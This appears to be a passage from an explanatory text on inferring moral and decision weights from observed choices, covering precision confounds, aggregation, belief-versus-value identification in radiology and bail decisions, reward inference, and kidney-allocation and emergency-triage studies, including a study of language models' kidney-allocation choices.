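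### Weights multiplied by precision

The logit formula contains an unknown that is easy to overlook. People differ in how noisily they answer, so the probability of choosing Patient A is really

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μd)),

where d is the difference between the weighted sums and μ is the person's precision. If a is the weight on a year of life and b the weight on a dependant, the answers reveal only μa and μb. Doubling both weights and halving the precision leaves every probability the same.

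This can mislead researchers when they compare groups. Suppose a group of tired nurses had coefficients less than a third as large as those of the woman who answered 40 questions. If the ratio of their coefficients was still 12, they would trade years for dependants at the same rate as she does but answer less consistently. It would be wrong to report that they care much less about dependants.

Reporting ratios of weights avoids this problem. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test of whether two sets of answers differ only in precision. The researcher fits both sets with the same weights, letting only the precision differ, and checks whether separate weights would fit significantly better. But with a single feature, there is no ratio to compare. If stressed people respond less to the number of lives at stake, they may care less about it or answer more carelessly, and we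 can't tell which from their choices alone.

### Features that never vary

If every patient in a survey would survive the operation, the answers can't show how much a respondent would give up to avoid a death in surgery. The weight on that risk is always multiplied by zero in the weighted sum, so any value fits. The answers also can't show the weight on a feature that varies between questions but not within them. If both patients in each pair have waited equally long, waiting time adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out.

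Software can hide the fact that the data don't determine a feature's weight. If a feature never varies, some programs drop it. Others, which penalize large coefficients to avoid fitting noise, give it a weight of zero, which a reader could mistake for a finding that people don't care about the feature. To estimate the weight, researchers need to vary the feature, which is easy in a survey but may be impossible with records from a hospital that has always followed the same policy.

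### Opposed absolutists who look like one moderate

Suppose half of a population would never kill a civilian and the other half would always save as many soldiers as possible. On average, they spare half the civilians and save half the soldiers in every scenario. A person who maximizes c × s makes the same choices on complete lines, so the averages look like the answers of one person with moderate views. If 60% refused to kill civilians, the averages would match the function c^0.6 × s^0.4.

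The average answers in Guzmán and colleagues' experiment changed with the exchange rate, so the participants can't all have been absolutists. But 367 of the 1,745 participants, or 21%, gave the same extreme answer throughout both frames, whatever the rate. The other 79% must therefore have responded to the rate more strongly than the averages suggest.

Averages can mislead even when everyone compromises. *Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022) describes two people with different preferences whose combined choices are identical to those of two people with the same preferences. In the war dilemma, one person might maximize √(c + 0.5) + √s, as if half a million more civilians were safe, while another maximizes √(c − 0.5) + √s, as if half a million fewer were. With 6 million soldiers at risk and a rate of 1.5, they choose as follows.

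| Utility function | Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| √(c + 0.5) + √s | 1.3 | 4.05 |
| √(c − 0.5) + √s | 1.9 | 3.15 |
| Average of the two | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| √c + √s | 1.6 | 3.6 |

The bottom two rows also match at every other rate at which both people compromise, so varying the rate would never reveal the disagreement.

The obvious remedy is to analyse individuals and report how their weights are distributed. Kübler and colleagues show that a researcher who has only totals can in theory still recover each person's preferences by observing how the totals change as individual budgets vary. This works only if the budgets vary widely enough or the preferences respond to them in suitable ways. Kübler and colleagues say that their results do not directly apply to empirical work.

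### Recovery as choices accumulate

Some of the uncertainty disappears as a person makes more choices. Kübler and colleagues note that any fixed number of choices leaves the ranking of at least one pair of bundles open. But if a researcher keeps observing her choices on new budget lines until they come arbitrarily close to every bundle in the range, a finite number of them will reveal any given strict preference between two bundles, though nobody can say in advance how many. Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1978 that, under certain conditions, preferences fitted to a growing set of such choices converge on the true one.

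Chambers and colleagues prove a similar result for choices between pairs. The options in the questions must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the researcher must eventually ask the person to compare every pair of the options used. Her preferences must also be "locally strict", meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, tiny changes to x and y can make x strictly better. This rules out regions of options among which she is indifferent.

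An example from Chambers and colleagues, adapted here to the war dilemma, shows that more data can't replace assumptions about what people value. A person always prefers to spare a larger share of the civilians. A researcher asks him about more and more shares between zero and one, but never about exactly zero. However many answers the researcher collects, they fit a function that starts at its maximum when no civilians survive, drops to its minimum at some share smaller than any he asked about, and climbs back to its maximum when all survive. As he asks about smaller shares, the minimum moves closer to zero. In the limit, he concludes that sparing nobody is as good as sparing everyone. He can rule out this function by assuming from the start that more survivors are better. Chambers and colleagues show that without such a restriction, a researcher can always find functions that fit the choices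 perfectly yet converge on indifference among all options.

To allow for mistaken answers, the researcher draws the pairs at random and picks the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. He only has to assume that the person is more likely than not to choose the option she prefers, so he doesn't need the logit formula. If the possible preferences are not too varied, the number of questions he needs has an upper limit, which depends on how much better the true preference predicts her answers than any clearly different one. Halving that advantage, say from two percentage points to one, quadruples the limit.

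These results concern rankings. In *Preference Identification* (2018), an early version of the same work, the researchers could show that fitted utility functions converge only if one selects them carefully. *Recovering utility* (2023) relaxes a different requirement, that more of a good always makes an option better. If the researcher can treat every rejected option as strictly worse than the chosen one, a suitable series of experiments recovers the preference as long as more of a good never makes an option worse. Someone who counts only a patient's first dependant meets that condition, since further dependants add nothing.

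Moral preferences don't always meet the conditions of these theorems. The theorems require a continuous preference, one that doesn't jump when the options change slightly. A person who considers soldiers only to break ties between equal numbers of civilians doesn't have a continuous preference. The theorems also assume that the preference ranks the options in the questions, but a priority about whole policies may not rank them.

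### Reporting a range

When many weights fit, a researcher can publish all of them and work out which decisions depend on the differences. If one of two patients who need a kidney has one dependant, the other has none, and a dependant is worth between 10 and 15 years and nothing else matters, the first patient should receive the kidney when the second would gain less than 10 years more from it than the first. The second should receive it when the difference is more than 15 years. Between those figures, the choices made so far don't determine who should receive it. A hospital could ask more questions or leave such cases to a committee, whereas software with a single fitted weight of 12 would decide nearly all of them without flagging the uncertainty.

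A range like this contains every weight that fits the observed choices, whereas a confidence interval measures how much an estimate might change with a different sample of answers. If someone refuses to sacrifice one civilian to save seven soldiers, asking her the same question a thousand more times would make us surer of that answer but would not raise the lower bound on her weight for a civilian above seven soldiers.

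The range is also only as reliable as the list of features and the formula used to compute it. Including waiting time widened the range for a dependant from 10–15 years to 6–15 years. A researcher who isn't sure which features matter should therefore compute the range for each plausible list and report how much it changes, even if the widest range leaves many cases undecided.

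## Separating values from beliefs, skill and constraints

In the war dilemma and the kidney surveys, the researchers told participants what each option would lead to. Doctors and judges rarely know this. A doctor has to guess whether a cough is pneumonia, and a judge has to guess whether a defendant released before trial will come back to court. Their choices depend both on their values and on how likely they think each outcome is, and an observer sees only the combined effect.

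### The threshold rule

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has a serious infection with probability p. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, and sending an infected patient home is a missed case. Let the loss be 1 for a false alarm and w for a missed case, each measured relative to the right decision.

If she treats, she makes a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If she doesn't treat, the expected cost is pw. Treating is therefore better when

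pw > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + w).

A doctor's trade-off weight, w, is the number of false alarms she would accept to avoid one missed case. An observer can infer it from the lowest risk, t, at which she treats, since w = (1 − t)/t. If she treats patients whose risk is 10% or higher, w is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

But the rule uses the doctor's estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose she overestimates every risk twofold. She still treats patients when she estimates their risk to be at least 10%, but this means she treats them when their true risk is at least 5%. An analyst who worked out this 5% threshold from good records and assumed her estimates were correct would infer a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19, more than twice her actual weight of 9. If she instead estimated every risk at half its true size, she would treat from a true risk of 20%, and the analyst would infer a weight of 4.

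Suppose the odds she believes are always k times the true odds. She treats when the believed odds exceed 1/w, which happens when the true odds exceed 1/(kw). The analyst can therefore recover only the product kw, because every pair of values with the same product leads to the same decisions. Observing her treat more patients would make the estimate of kw more precise but would not separate k from w. The same problem affects weights inferred from how emergency departments order their patients and from how fast people drive.

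Tests for racial bias have the same problem. Suppose a judge detains Black defendants whose risk of missing court is at least 20% and white defendants whose risk is at least 25%. If her beliefs are accurate, she puts a weight of 4 on a missed court date by a Black defendant and 3 on one by a white defendant. But she might instead apply a weight of 3 to everyone and overestimate the risk that Black defendants pose. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses "racial bias" for both possibilities, and standard tests based on outcomes detect both without distinguishing between them. Either is a reason to object to the judge's decisions, but better information about risk would help only if her beliefs were wrong.

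### Skill that looks like caution

Two doctors with the same values and no overall tendency to exaggerate risk can still treat very different numbers of patients if one is better at telling who is ill. For example, two radiologists might each read 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia. Each sorts the X-rays into "suspicious" and "clear", knows how often each label is right, and gives a missed case a weight of 9.

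| | Suspicious X-rays | Risk if suspicious | Risk if clear | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled | 200 | 46% | 1% | 8 |
| Less skilled | 400 | 19% | 4% | 24 |

Both radiologists follow the threshold rule and diagnose pneumonia whenever the risk is above 10%, so both diagnose every suspicious patient. An analyst who looked only at each radiologist's number of diagnoses would conclude that the second worries far more about missing a case.

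The number of missed cases shows that caution alone doesn't explain the difference between the two radiologists. If they were equally skilled and the second was simply more cautious, she would diagnose everyone the first did and some others. She would then miss at most eight cases, but she misses 24. This comparison works only if both radiologists receive similar patients, since the second might otherwise miss more cases because more of her patients are ill.

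*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) applies this reasoning to radiologists who read chest X-rays for the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on who is working at the time, so assignment within a hospital is close to random. The paper counts a case as missed if the radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia but the patient was diagnosed with it within the next ten days.

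Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases. Different weights alone can't explain this. If radiologists differed only in their weights, each additional diagnosis would either catch a case or be a false alarm, so moving patients to a radiologist who diagnoses more of them would never increase the number of missed cases. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The same move in percentiles of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

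"Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill: Evidence from Radiologists" estimates skill and weights separately by assuming that a patient's true condition and the radiologist's impression of it follow a joint normal distribution. Skill is the correlation between the condition and the impression. Once skill is known, the cut-off at which a radiologist makes a diagnosis reveals how much weight they give a missed case relative to a false alarm. According to the fitted model, radiologists consider a missed case worse, so the less skilled ones sensibly diagnose on weaker evidence. Differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in their decisions.

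These estimates depend on the assumption that the distribution is bell-shaped. Each radiologist provides one diagnosis rate and one miss rate. If the distribution can take any shape, many combinations of skill and weight can produce the same two rates. Chan and colleagues therefore say that skill and preference "may be partially identified". The finding that a single level of skill can't explain the pattern is more secure, because it requires only comparable patients and a reasonable count of missed cases.

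Skill does not explain every difference in caution, as a 2026 study of tumours in the parotid, a salivary gland, illustrates. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* separates how well six examiners distinguished malignant from benign tumours, a quantity called d′, from how readily they called a tumour malignant. In the usual model, an examiner's impression of a tumour is a number that is on average d′ higher for malignant tumours, and the examiner calls a tumour malignant if the number is above a cut-off. If a share q of tumours are malignant, the best cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, is

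ln[(1 − q)/(qw)] / d′.

A lower d′ moves the cut-off further from the midpoint but can't move it to the other side. The two least accurate examiners, with d′ of 0.97 and 0.83, had cut-offs below the midpoint, while the other four had cut-offs above it, one of them only just. If the model is right and all six knew how common malignant tumours were, lower skill alone can't explain why the cut-offs fell on different sides. The two examiners probably either worried more about missing a cancer or thought cancer was more common, but we can't tell which from these data.

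### Could any weights and accurate beliefs explain the decisions?

An analyst who can't estimate someone's weights may still be able to show that no weights would explain her decisions unless her beliefs were wrong. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022; journal version 2024) provides a test for this and applies it to New York judges' pretrial release decisions.

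The test allows a judge to place any weight on a missed court date and to know things about defendants that are not in the records. It requires her beliefs to be accurate on average for defendants with the same recorded features. The analyst also has to separate recorded features that may affect how much a mistake matters to the judge, such as race or age, from those that may affect only how risky she thinks the defendant is, such as earlier missed court dates.

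The judge has one risk threshold for all defendants who are alike in every feature that may affect her weight, so she releases those below it and detains those above it. If we group these defendants by their other features, the share who miss court must be at or below the threshold in every released group, and the share who would have missed court must be at or above it in every detained group. The judge fails the test if one of her released groups misses court at a higher rate than the highest rate one of her detained groups could have had.

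Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released, so Rambachan uses the decisions of more lenient judges to limit the possibilities. Suppose one judge releases 70% of a group of defendants, and 10% of those released miss court, which is 7% of the group. A more lenient judge releases 90% of a similar group, and 10% of those released miss court, which is 9% of the group. At most, everyone the lenient judge detained would also have missed court, for a total of 9% + 10% = 19% of the group. The defendants the first judge released account for 7 of those 19 percentage points, so the 30% she detained account for at most 12. Therefore, at most 12/30 = 40% of the defendants she detained would have missed court.

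If 45% of the defendants she released from another group missed court, her threshold would have to be both at least 45% and at most 40%, which is impossible, so she fails. If the highest share in any released group was instead 25%, and the lowest upper limit for any detained group was 40%, she passes. Her threshold is then between 25% and 40%, which means she weighs a missed court date as heavily as 1.5 to 3 unnecessary detentions.

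Both the division of features and the limits on detained defendants' behaviour are necessary. If every feature could affect the judge's weight, each group could have its own threshold, and judges would pass as long as the detained defendants in each group could have been at least as risky as the released ones. If detained defendants could have done anything, a judge's decisions could be explained by supposing that all of them would have missed court and that the judge knew it.

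Rambachan's main sample contains 569,256 cases heard by 265 judges from 2008 to 2013. The judges rotated shifts, so the assignment of defendants was close to random within a court and shift. He tested the 25 judges with the most cases. For each judge, he used data on defendants released by other judges to predict risk, divided defendants into ten groups by predicted risk, and looked for contradictions between the groups.

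| Features that may affect the judge's weight | Judges who fail | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The corrected figures mean that between five and eight of the 25 judges failed. Rambachan concludes that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, but these 25 were the busiest judges rather than a random sample, so the figure may not hold for the others.

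The judges who failed reacted too little to the evidence about risk. Suppose one group has an 80% risk of missing court and another has a 20% risk, but a judge believes the risks are 67% and 33%. The true odds differ by a factor of 16, but the judge believes they differ by a factor of 4. The judges' largest contradictions all involved defendants in the highest or lowest fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants.

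A judge can fail the test without making prediction mistakes if she cares about a feature that the analyst assumed was irrelevant to her weights. For example, she might consider it worse to detain someone with no criminal record, even if that person is just as likely to miss court. She might also be trying to prevent new crimes, though Rambachan found similar results when he counted both new crimes and missed court dates.

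A judge can also pass the test while being badly wrong about risk. The doctor who doubles every risk would pass, because a weight of 19 and accurate beliefs would explain all her decisions. The test detects mistakes that distort how risky people seem relative to each other, such as overestimating low risks and underestimating high ones, but not mistakes that raise or lower all risks together, which most directly distort an inferred weight.

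Locating the mistakes is still useful for policy. Rambachan simulated having an algorithm take over decisions from the judges who failed. The algorithm never did worse than those judges when it took over only the decisions about the riskiest and safest defendants. Full automation, however, could reduce worst-case welfare by up to 25% when the policymaker's weights were close to those the judges seemed to use, probably because the judges knew things the algorithm did not.

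How much judges know beyond the records is in dispute. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An analyst who wants to attribute an odd decision to private information therefore needs some evidence that the judge had such information and used it well.

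### Constraints the analyst doesn't see

A doctor may have accurate beliefs and still not act on her own weight, because something else limits or influences her decision. If beds are scarce, admitting one patient means turning away another. Write b for the value of the bed to the next patient, measured in false alarms. Admitting someone now has an expected cost of 1 − p + b, so the doctor admits when

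p > (1 + b)/(1 + w).

A doctor might give a missed case 9 times the weight of an unnecessary admission. If the ward is nearly full, she might also count taking up a bed as a harm equal to 1.5 unnecessary admissions, and so admit only patients whose risk is at least 25%. An analyst who didn't know that the ward was nearly full would infer a weight of 3 and conclude that she cared less about missed cases than she does. If he knew how many beds were free each day, he could estimate her weight from the days with beds to spare.

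Other constraints make a doctor look more cautious than she is. All the doctors below treat from a true risk of 5%.

| Why she treats from 5% | Her own weight on a missed case | Risk she believes |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks missed cases are very bad | 19 | 5% |
| She overestimates risks twofold | 9 | 10% |
| She fears a lawsuit, which adds 10 to the cost of a missed case | 9 | 5% |
| The hospital's protocol tells her to | Unknown | Unknown |

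If a decision-maker always follows a protocol, her decisions reveal nothing about her own trade-off weight. They may reveal the weight of whoever wrote the protocol, though the author may also have considered the risk of lawsuits.

Albright (2024) found evidence that bail judges' decisions partly reflect concern for their own reputations. Some cases came with an algorithm's recommendation, and a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the damage to a judge's reputation if a released defendant committed a violent crime. If so, the weight on public safety inferred from decisions without recommendations would include the judge's fear of blame. That weight would appear to fall once recommendations were introduced, even if the judge cared just as much about public safety.

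Time is a constraint that the decision-maker partly controls. Suppose the less skilled radiologist in the earlier example could match her colleague by spending ten more minutes on each X-ray. With a weight of 9 on missed cases, her 324 false alarms and 24 missed cases do as much harm as 324 + 9 × 24 = 540 false alarms, compared with 108 + 9 × 8 = 180 for her colleague. The extra time would prevent harm equal to 0.36 false alarms per X-ray. If she knows this and still hurries, ten minutes must be worth at least that much to her or to waiting patients. Her errors would then reflect the value of that time, not an inability to read X-rays or indifference to pneumonia.

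The economist Andrew Caplin and his co-authors developed tests for this kind of behaviour, called rational inattention. The tests need data on how often a person chooses each option in each true state of the world, such as how often a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia when it is present and when it is absent. In 2015 Caplin and Daniel Martin showed that a person who makes good use of whatever she noticed could not do better by switching every instance of one choice to another. This puts the more skilled radiologist's threshold between 1%, the risk among the patients she cleared, and 46%, the risk among those she diagnosed. Her weight could therefore be anywhere from 1.2 to 99.

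In the same year Caplin and Mark Dean added a condition on how attention responds to incentives. If a person faces several situations with different stakes, she should not be able to gain overall by exchanging the attention she gave one for the attention she gave another. Like GARP, the condition rules out cycles, and it doesn't require the researcher to know how burdensome attention is. Rambachan notes that such tests have mostly stayed in the laboratory because the data they need are hard to collect elsewhere. For example, a hospital never learns the true state of many patients it sends home.

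### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors

So far the analyst has assumed that the doctor is trying to help her patients and makes mistakes of a particular kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the analyst could infer without any such assumption. They represent a person as a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases, blind spots and skills. They suppose the analyst already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. He then tries to work out the reward function and the planner from that behaviour.

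He can't, because any reward function fits if he chooses the planner to match. Three explanations of the doctor who treats from a 5% risk show how little her behaviour rules out:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and she does it perfectly.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst action by her own standards.

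A preference for simplicity gives little reason to reject these absurd explanations, because no explanation that fits the doctor's behaviour can be much simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the doctor's behaviour, so any explanation that fits must contain enough information to do that. Each absurd explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code.

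A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the decision-maker's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture supported by examples, not a proof.

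Their conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. We can take any sensible explanation, reverse the sign of its reward function, and have the planner reverse it back before acting. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a doctor who wants her patients to recover from one who wants them to die and is systematically wrong about how to bring that about. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

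The analyst needs assumptions he can't derive from behaviour, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare the need for them to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The earlier tests for cycles needed a similar assumption, that more survivors are better.

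### How much the extra assumptions have to do

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will make it possible to infer the rest. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, which suggests that they already share such assumptions.

The studies of radiologists and judges partly support this hope. Rambachan assumes that a judge never prefers to detain someone who would have come to court or to release someone who would not. Hardly anyone would dispute this, and it rules out the judge with reversed goals. His assumption about which features may affect a judge's weights is more open to dispute. He suggests defending it with earlier research or laws about what judges may consider, or trying several versions and reporting how the results change.

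The assumptions that rule out absurd explanations are therefore easy to accept, but they don't settle whether the doctor's weight is 9 or 19, because a decent doctor who is trying to help her patients could have either. Assuming that her errors are random would not help, because a consistent error would then be mistaken for a preference. The logit models described earlier make this assumption, so they would attribute the effect of her exaggerated fear of infection to a high weight.

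*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists' models, which specify people's preferences, beliefs and constraints, with reinforcement learning models, which consist of a reward function and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. A researcher who infers only a reward function from someone's behaviour still has to assume something about that person's beliefs. If the researcher uses the true probabilities instead of the ones the person believed, he will make the same mistake as the analyst who inferred a weight of 19.

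The most direct remedy is to collect data on beliefs. The analyst could ask the doctor to estimate each patient's risk before she decides, and compare her estimates with what happened to similar patients. If she says 10% when the true figure is 5%, he can correct the inferred weight from 19 to 9. But she may not act on the estimate she states, especially if she expects to have to justify her decision.

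He could also observe her on a task with a known goal. If he pays her the same amount for every correct diagnosis of old X-rays, she should diagnose pneumonia when she thinks the risk is above 50%. If she starts doing so at a true risk of 32%, her believed odds are about 2.1 times the true odds, the same error that turns a weight of 9 into 19. He can measure her bias this way without asking her to state a probability, but he has to assume that she makes the same error with real patients.

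If neither kind of data is available, he can still report how the weight depends on the error. A doctor who starts treating at a true risk of 5% has a weight of 19 if her beliefs are accurate, 9 if she thinks the risk is twice as high as it is, and 4 if she thinks it is four times as high. Someone who knows how doctors usually misjudge this infection can decide which of these weights is most plausible.

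## Weights inferred from triage and organ allocation

When patients outnumber the available organs or doctors, someone has to decide who goes first, and each decision implies weights on the features that affected it. Researchers have estimated these weights from survey answers about imaginary patients, the order in which emergency departments called real patients, and the rules that ranked candidates for donated lungs.

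### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange matches such pairs so that each donor gives to another pair's patient. Several sets of swaps often produce the same number of transplants, so the software has to choose among them. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues used people's moral judgments to break these ties.

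The researchers first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four features that ought to affect who gets a kidney and four that ought not to. Age was the most common suggestion for what ought to count, with 80 mentions. Health behaviours such as diet and drug use had 53, and other health problems had 44. The researchers kept these three features and gave each two values, making eight possible patients. The patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then each chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

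The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a positive score p for each patient. The probability that a participant chooses patient i over patient j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

This is the logit formula with p = e^V, so a patient with four times another's score has odds of 4 to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Share of choices won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
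| 30 | Rare | In remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | In remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | In remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

On average, being 30 instead of 70 multiplied a patient's odds by about 11. Drinking rarely multiplied them by about 8, and having had no cancer by about 3.5. Age counted most, but the other two together could outweigh it. A 70-year-old who drank rarely and had never had cancer scored twice as high as a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

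The scores measure how likely a randomly chosen participant is to prefer one patient to another. As Freedman and colleagues point out, a score four times as high doesn't make a patient's life four times as important. If every participant thought one patient had a very slightly better claim and answered without error, that patient's score would be infinitely higher. The participants also never compared one patient with two, so their answers can't show whether saving a young patient is worth losing two old ones. The researchers therefore never let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their software works in two steps:

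1. Find the largest possible number of transplants, treating all patients alike.
2. Among the sets of swaps that achieve this number, choose the one whose patients have the highest total score.

They compared this software with a version that broke ties arbitrarily, running each through 20 simulations of five years. Both versions matched about 61.7% of pairs. The arbitrary version matched every kind of patient at about that rate, but the new one matched patients with the highest score nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Compared with the arbitrary version, it matched patients with the top three scores more often and those with the bottom three less often.

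Nearly all the gains and losses were among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. A 70-year-old heavy drinker's chance of getting a kidney stayed about the same in an easily matched pair but fell substantially if the drinker had type O blood.

The researchers then replaced the scores with numbers that kept the same order but ranged only from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. The software therefore needed little more than a ranking of the eight patients to break ties, and errors in the size of the scores did little harm.

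The choice of features is easier to criticize. Eighteen people suggested that dependants should count and five that they should not, but the researchers dropped dependants because far fewer people mentioned them than the top three features. The question was open-ended, so some participants may have cared about dependants without thinking to list them. The instructions also gave age as an example, which the researchers admit probably raised its total. They defend the example by saying that people often suggested age in informal trials and that US kidney policy already considers it to some extent.

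A feature can also be left out deliberately, as race was, because most participants did not consider it an acceptable basis for priority. Freedman and colleagues accept that subtler bias could still enter through the other features. They want medical experts to help set any weights for real use, but they doubt that medical training helps anyone decide how much priority a patient should get for having small children.

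### Comparing policies instead of patients

According to Keswani and colleagues, Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos's work on the triage of COVID-19 patients asked people to compare whole policies for allocating resources, which differed in their effects on welfare, rather than choose between two patients.

Suppose one policy for allocating intensive care beds would save 600 of 1,000 patients, including 20% of those over 70, and another would save 570, including 40% of those over 70. Someone who prefers the second policy accepts 30 more deaths to raise the survival rate of older patients by 20 percentage points. If her utility function is a weighted sum of total lives saved and the survival rate of older patients, each percentage point is worth at least 1.5 lives to her.

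A question like this lets people express a concern about the whole pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si show that choices between two patients can fail to reveal such a concern. But respondents have to trust the predicted consequences, and they can react only to the ones they are shown. If the summary gives survival rates by age but not by disability, respondents can't object to how a policy treats disabled patients.

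### Language models and kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to choose which patient should receive a kidney. One set of 14 choices, which McElfresh and colleagues had earlier given to people, described patients by age, drinking and number of dependants. Each model answered this set 60 times.

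Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they differed over dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured patients with more dependants when only the number of dependants differed, but their choices differed from people's when age and drinking varied too. A survey that varied one feature at a time would not have shown this difference in weights.

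People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models fail to represent reasonable disagreement. The comparison is fair if a hospital consults one model instead of many people. It is less informative about whether models are unusually rigid, because the human answers came from different people, and a single person answering 60 times would also vary less than a crowd.

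Unlike people, the models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made them express more indecision, but their pattern of uncertainty still differed from people's.

### Who the emergency department calls next

Ding, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, studied staff managing real patient queues rather than survey respondents. They used more than 186,000 admissions to the four largest emergency departments in the Vancouver area between April 2013 and November 2014. Nurses there assign each patient to one of five levels of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale. Level 1 patients should see a doctor immediately, and the target times for levels 2 to 5 are 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes.

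The scale doesn't specify whom to call next. When patients at levels 2 and 3 were both waiting, staff called someone from level 3, the less urgent level, 57.1% of the time. Within a single level, they departed from the order of arrival 39.7% of the time for level 2 and 52.8% for level 3.

That last figure doesn't show that staff preferred less urgent patients. If four level 3 patients and one level 2 patient are waiting, a random choice would be a level 3 patient 80% of the time. To estimate what staff gave priority to, Ding and colleagues treated each call as a choice among everyone in the waiting room. Their logit model estimates how bad staff consider one more minute of waiting to be for each patient, based on the patient's triage level and how long they have waited. The worse staff consider it, the more likely they are to call that patient next.

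The penalty rose with waiting time up to a point, then stayed nearly constant at most triage levels. The numbers below are invented to illustrate such a pattern.

| Minutes waited | Cost of another minute, level 2 | Cost of another minute, level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 120 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Here the cost rises by 0.1 a minute until the target time. A level 3 patient who has waited 20 minutes has a cost of 3, the same as a level 2 patient who has just arrived, so 20 minutes of waiting makes up for the difference in urgency. But the level 3 patient's priority stops rising after 30 minutes. If level 2 patients keep arriving, each one who has waited 15 minutes will have a higher priority than a level 3 patient who has waited two hours.

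The real staff behaved similarly. A patient at a less urgent level could overtake a more urgent one by waiting longer, but past the turning point the order of arrival mattered less. Ding and colleagues object that this can leave some patients waiting unjustifiably long and falls short of the usual first-come, first-served standard of fairness.

The curve is not reliable evidence of how bad the staff think waiting is, because its turning points came close to the official target times and in the same order. None of the four departments rewarded or punished staff over the targets, but hospitals have to report how often they meet them, and the results are public. Once a patient has waited past the target, calling them sooner no longer improves that figure. Park told Medical Xpress (2019) that doctors might unconsciously favour patients who are still within the target time. If he is right, the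 flat part of the curve reflects the target's influence and would move if the health service changed the target.

Working conditions also affected the order in which staff saw patients. Ding and colleagues found that staff chose patients differently around the end of a doctor's shift. *Who is Next*, another study of emergency departments, found that the choice between patients who would need a hospital bed and those who would go home depended on how badly the department was blocked. As with the doctor whose ward was nearly full, an analyst could mistake a shortage of beds for a low weight on the sickest patients.

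A hidden feature could even produce the flat curve. Suppose a nurse sees that a level 3 patient is comfortable and repeatedly calls others first. The patient's wait grows because her priority is low, but in a model that includes only triage level and waiting time, it would look as if long waits don't raise priority. To deal with this, Ding and colleagues included in their model an unobserved priority for each patient that stays the same from one call to the next. This allows for a patient who looks well throughout, but not for one who visibly gets better or worse while waiting.

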